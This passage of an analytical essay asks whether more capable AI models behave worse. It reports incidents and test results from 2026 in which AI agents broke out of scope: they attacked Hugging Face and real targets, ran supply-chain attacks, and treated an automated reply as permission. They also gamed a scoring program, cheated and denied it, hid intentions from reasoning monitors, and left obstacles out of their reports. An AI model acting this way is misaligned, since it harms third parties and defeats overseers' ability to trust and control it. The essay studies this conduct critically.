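Error-incoherence also measures consistency only on the chosen task. A machine that cared only about sand might answer exam questions at random and still pursue sand with perfect consistency. These results are therefore compatible with the coherent preferences in *Utility Engineering*, since a model can rank outcomes consistently in one-letter replies and still carry out a long task erratically.

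Averaging several attempts makes a model's answers more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Agents acting in the world usually can't average their actions, because they can't undo them and try again. But the researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to help. A group of agents that share their findings might also correct many of each other's mistakes.

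### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigators' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), communicated through an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had developed a method of cheating that worked throughout the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and METR's investigators concluded that the apparent motive was to learn how the scoring program worked.

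The agents attacked to get a good score, and nothing in this account suggests that they sought power for its own sake. Their skill gave them more ways to get that score, including ways the test did not allow. Days of coordinated work towards one end also look very different from an industrial accident. One incident cannot overturn a statistical trend across exams and coding tasks, but this one resembles the case that Hägele and colleagues set aside, in which what is rewarded differs from what the developers want.

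The motive was reconstructed after the fact. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, so the agents' records were not fully reliable.

Other tests have produced similar behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported in July 2026 that every model it had examined for cheating attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI also disclosed, in its *Incident Report*, that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters to measure their full ability. The instructions listed the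 simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and that models from another company caused the rest.

### Successive models on the same tests

Finding out whether more capable models behave worse requires giving several models the same test, because incidents happen under different conditions. In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%.

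The targets in these tests were simulated, so nobody was harmed, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra may also have detected signs of the simulation. This could bias the figures in either direction, since a model that detects a simulation might attack because there are no real victims, or hold back because it is probably being watched. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the permitted targets more clearly, Astra still attacked occasionally.

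Astra did better than the older models in one respect, as it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra gave the opposite result. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for Astra.

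The next table compares these results with those from a test of pure skill that AISI published in December. The models had to take over a well-defended simulated company network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack outside the permitted scope (AISI) | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
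| Went beyond the authorised target on a hard or impossible task (OpenAI) | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| Took over the defended network, as instructed (AISI) | no completed run | every completed run |

The more capable model behaved worse on one test of staying within bounds and better on the other. Both results can be true, because a model can learn to respect a limit in one kind of situation and ignore it in another. OpenAI designed its test around a failure that had already happened, and a company can train a model against failures it knows about. AISI warned that a full assessment also has to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

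Finding zero violations also does not rule them out. If a model broke the rules in 3% of such cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its portrayal of Astra as far better behaved. OpenAI did describe those findings in the *system card*, the developer's report on a model's safety tests.

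Later versions do not show a steady trend either. In late September OpenAI said it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" or how it told users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

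GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly more capable than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. In AISI's December test, it typically needed 15 hours to take over the network, compared with 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at less than half the cost. It is also the first model released by OpenAI to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's review of the model's system card. Yet OpenAI found that it behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, though it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

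The reviewer expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so treats equal scores as a sign of decline. Some evidence supports this expectation. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from programs that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had already warned that the earlier Astra could evade such monitoring, though mostly in tests that instructed it to. These findings weaken good test behaviour as evidence of how models behave elsewhere, but they do not show that behaviour got worse.

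### Ability, inclination and training

A model's rate of completed attacks is the share of runs in which it attempts one, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose that Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and that 21% of Sol's attempts and 97% of Astra's succeeded. Sol would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in about 29%. AISI's figures would then reflect greater ability alone, with no change in inclination to attack.

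The December test makes this explanation more plausible, because it shows a large difference in skill between the two models. It doesn't measure inclination, since AISI had told the models to take over the network. But ability is probably not the whole explanation. AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity, such as deceiving developers under false identities, more often than the older models did. Some of these steps take little technical skill, so Astra may have been more inclined to take them. The clearest evidence of inclination would be the share of runs in which each model began an attack, whether or not it succeeded.

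Developers also change how they train each model, so a change in inclination may not come from greater capability. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to alignment improvements, from the data in its initial training to the grading of its actions in later training. If these changes caused the fall from 48% to 0%, a less capable model might have improved just as much with the same training. Different training could also make a more capable model behave worse.

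Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, even in scenarios outside the training. The experiment was not meant to make the model more intelligent. It gives the orthogonality thesis a little support, since developers could change a system's preferences without first changing its capability.

To separate the effect of capability from that of training, researchers would have to vary one and hold the other fixed. The small networks in *The Hot Mess of AI* come close to this, because they learned the same task and differed mainly in size. Commercial models rarely allow such a comparison. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a company's training data for earlier cases of the same misbehaviour. METR also says it would help to remove parts of the data, retrain the model and see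 whether the behaviour changes. Without experiments like these, comparing Sol with Astra cannot show how additional intelligence affects a model's goals.

### Extending the trend

Even if capability alone had caused the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, two data points would fit many curves. If each new model added the same 22.9 percentage points, the rate would reach about 98% after three more models and an impossible 121% after four. If each model instead multiplied the odds of an attack by the same factor, about 6, the rate would be 72% for the next model and 94% for the one after, then approach 100% without reaching it. The rate could also fall to zero if developers trained against the behaviour, as Astra's result did on OpenAI's test. A later model that also scored 0% on that test might be safer than Astra, but the test could not show it.

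These charts also cannot show unlimited capability. *Utility Engineering* measures capability by an exam score, which cannot exceed 100%. Extending a trend to 100% would describe a model that answers every exam question correctly, which is far from omniscience. A model that scored 100% on AISI's test would always complete an attack in that simulation, but the score would not show how much damage the model could or would do elsewhere.

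The conditions would also change long before capability became unlimited. Every model in these tests ran on computers that people controlled and could switch off. A machine that cooperates only while it depends on people could pass every test, but arguments about near-absolute power concern what it would do once it no longer depended on them. The tests would therefore be least informative about such a machine when its goals mattered most. Good behaviour by today's models thus does not support the belief that unlimited intelligence would be benevolent, although misbehaviour by them does not prove that a far more intelligent model would misbehave.

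Finally, developers respond to how their models behave. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after its agents gained access to outside computers, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI also considered GPT-6.1 Astra unsatisfactory and never released it, so a chart of released models leaves it out. Such a chart reflects decisions about what to train and release as well as the effects of capability, much as the world's population after 1970 reflected decisions about how many children to have.
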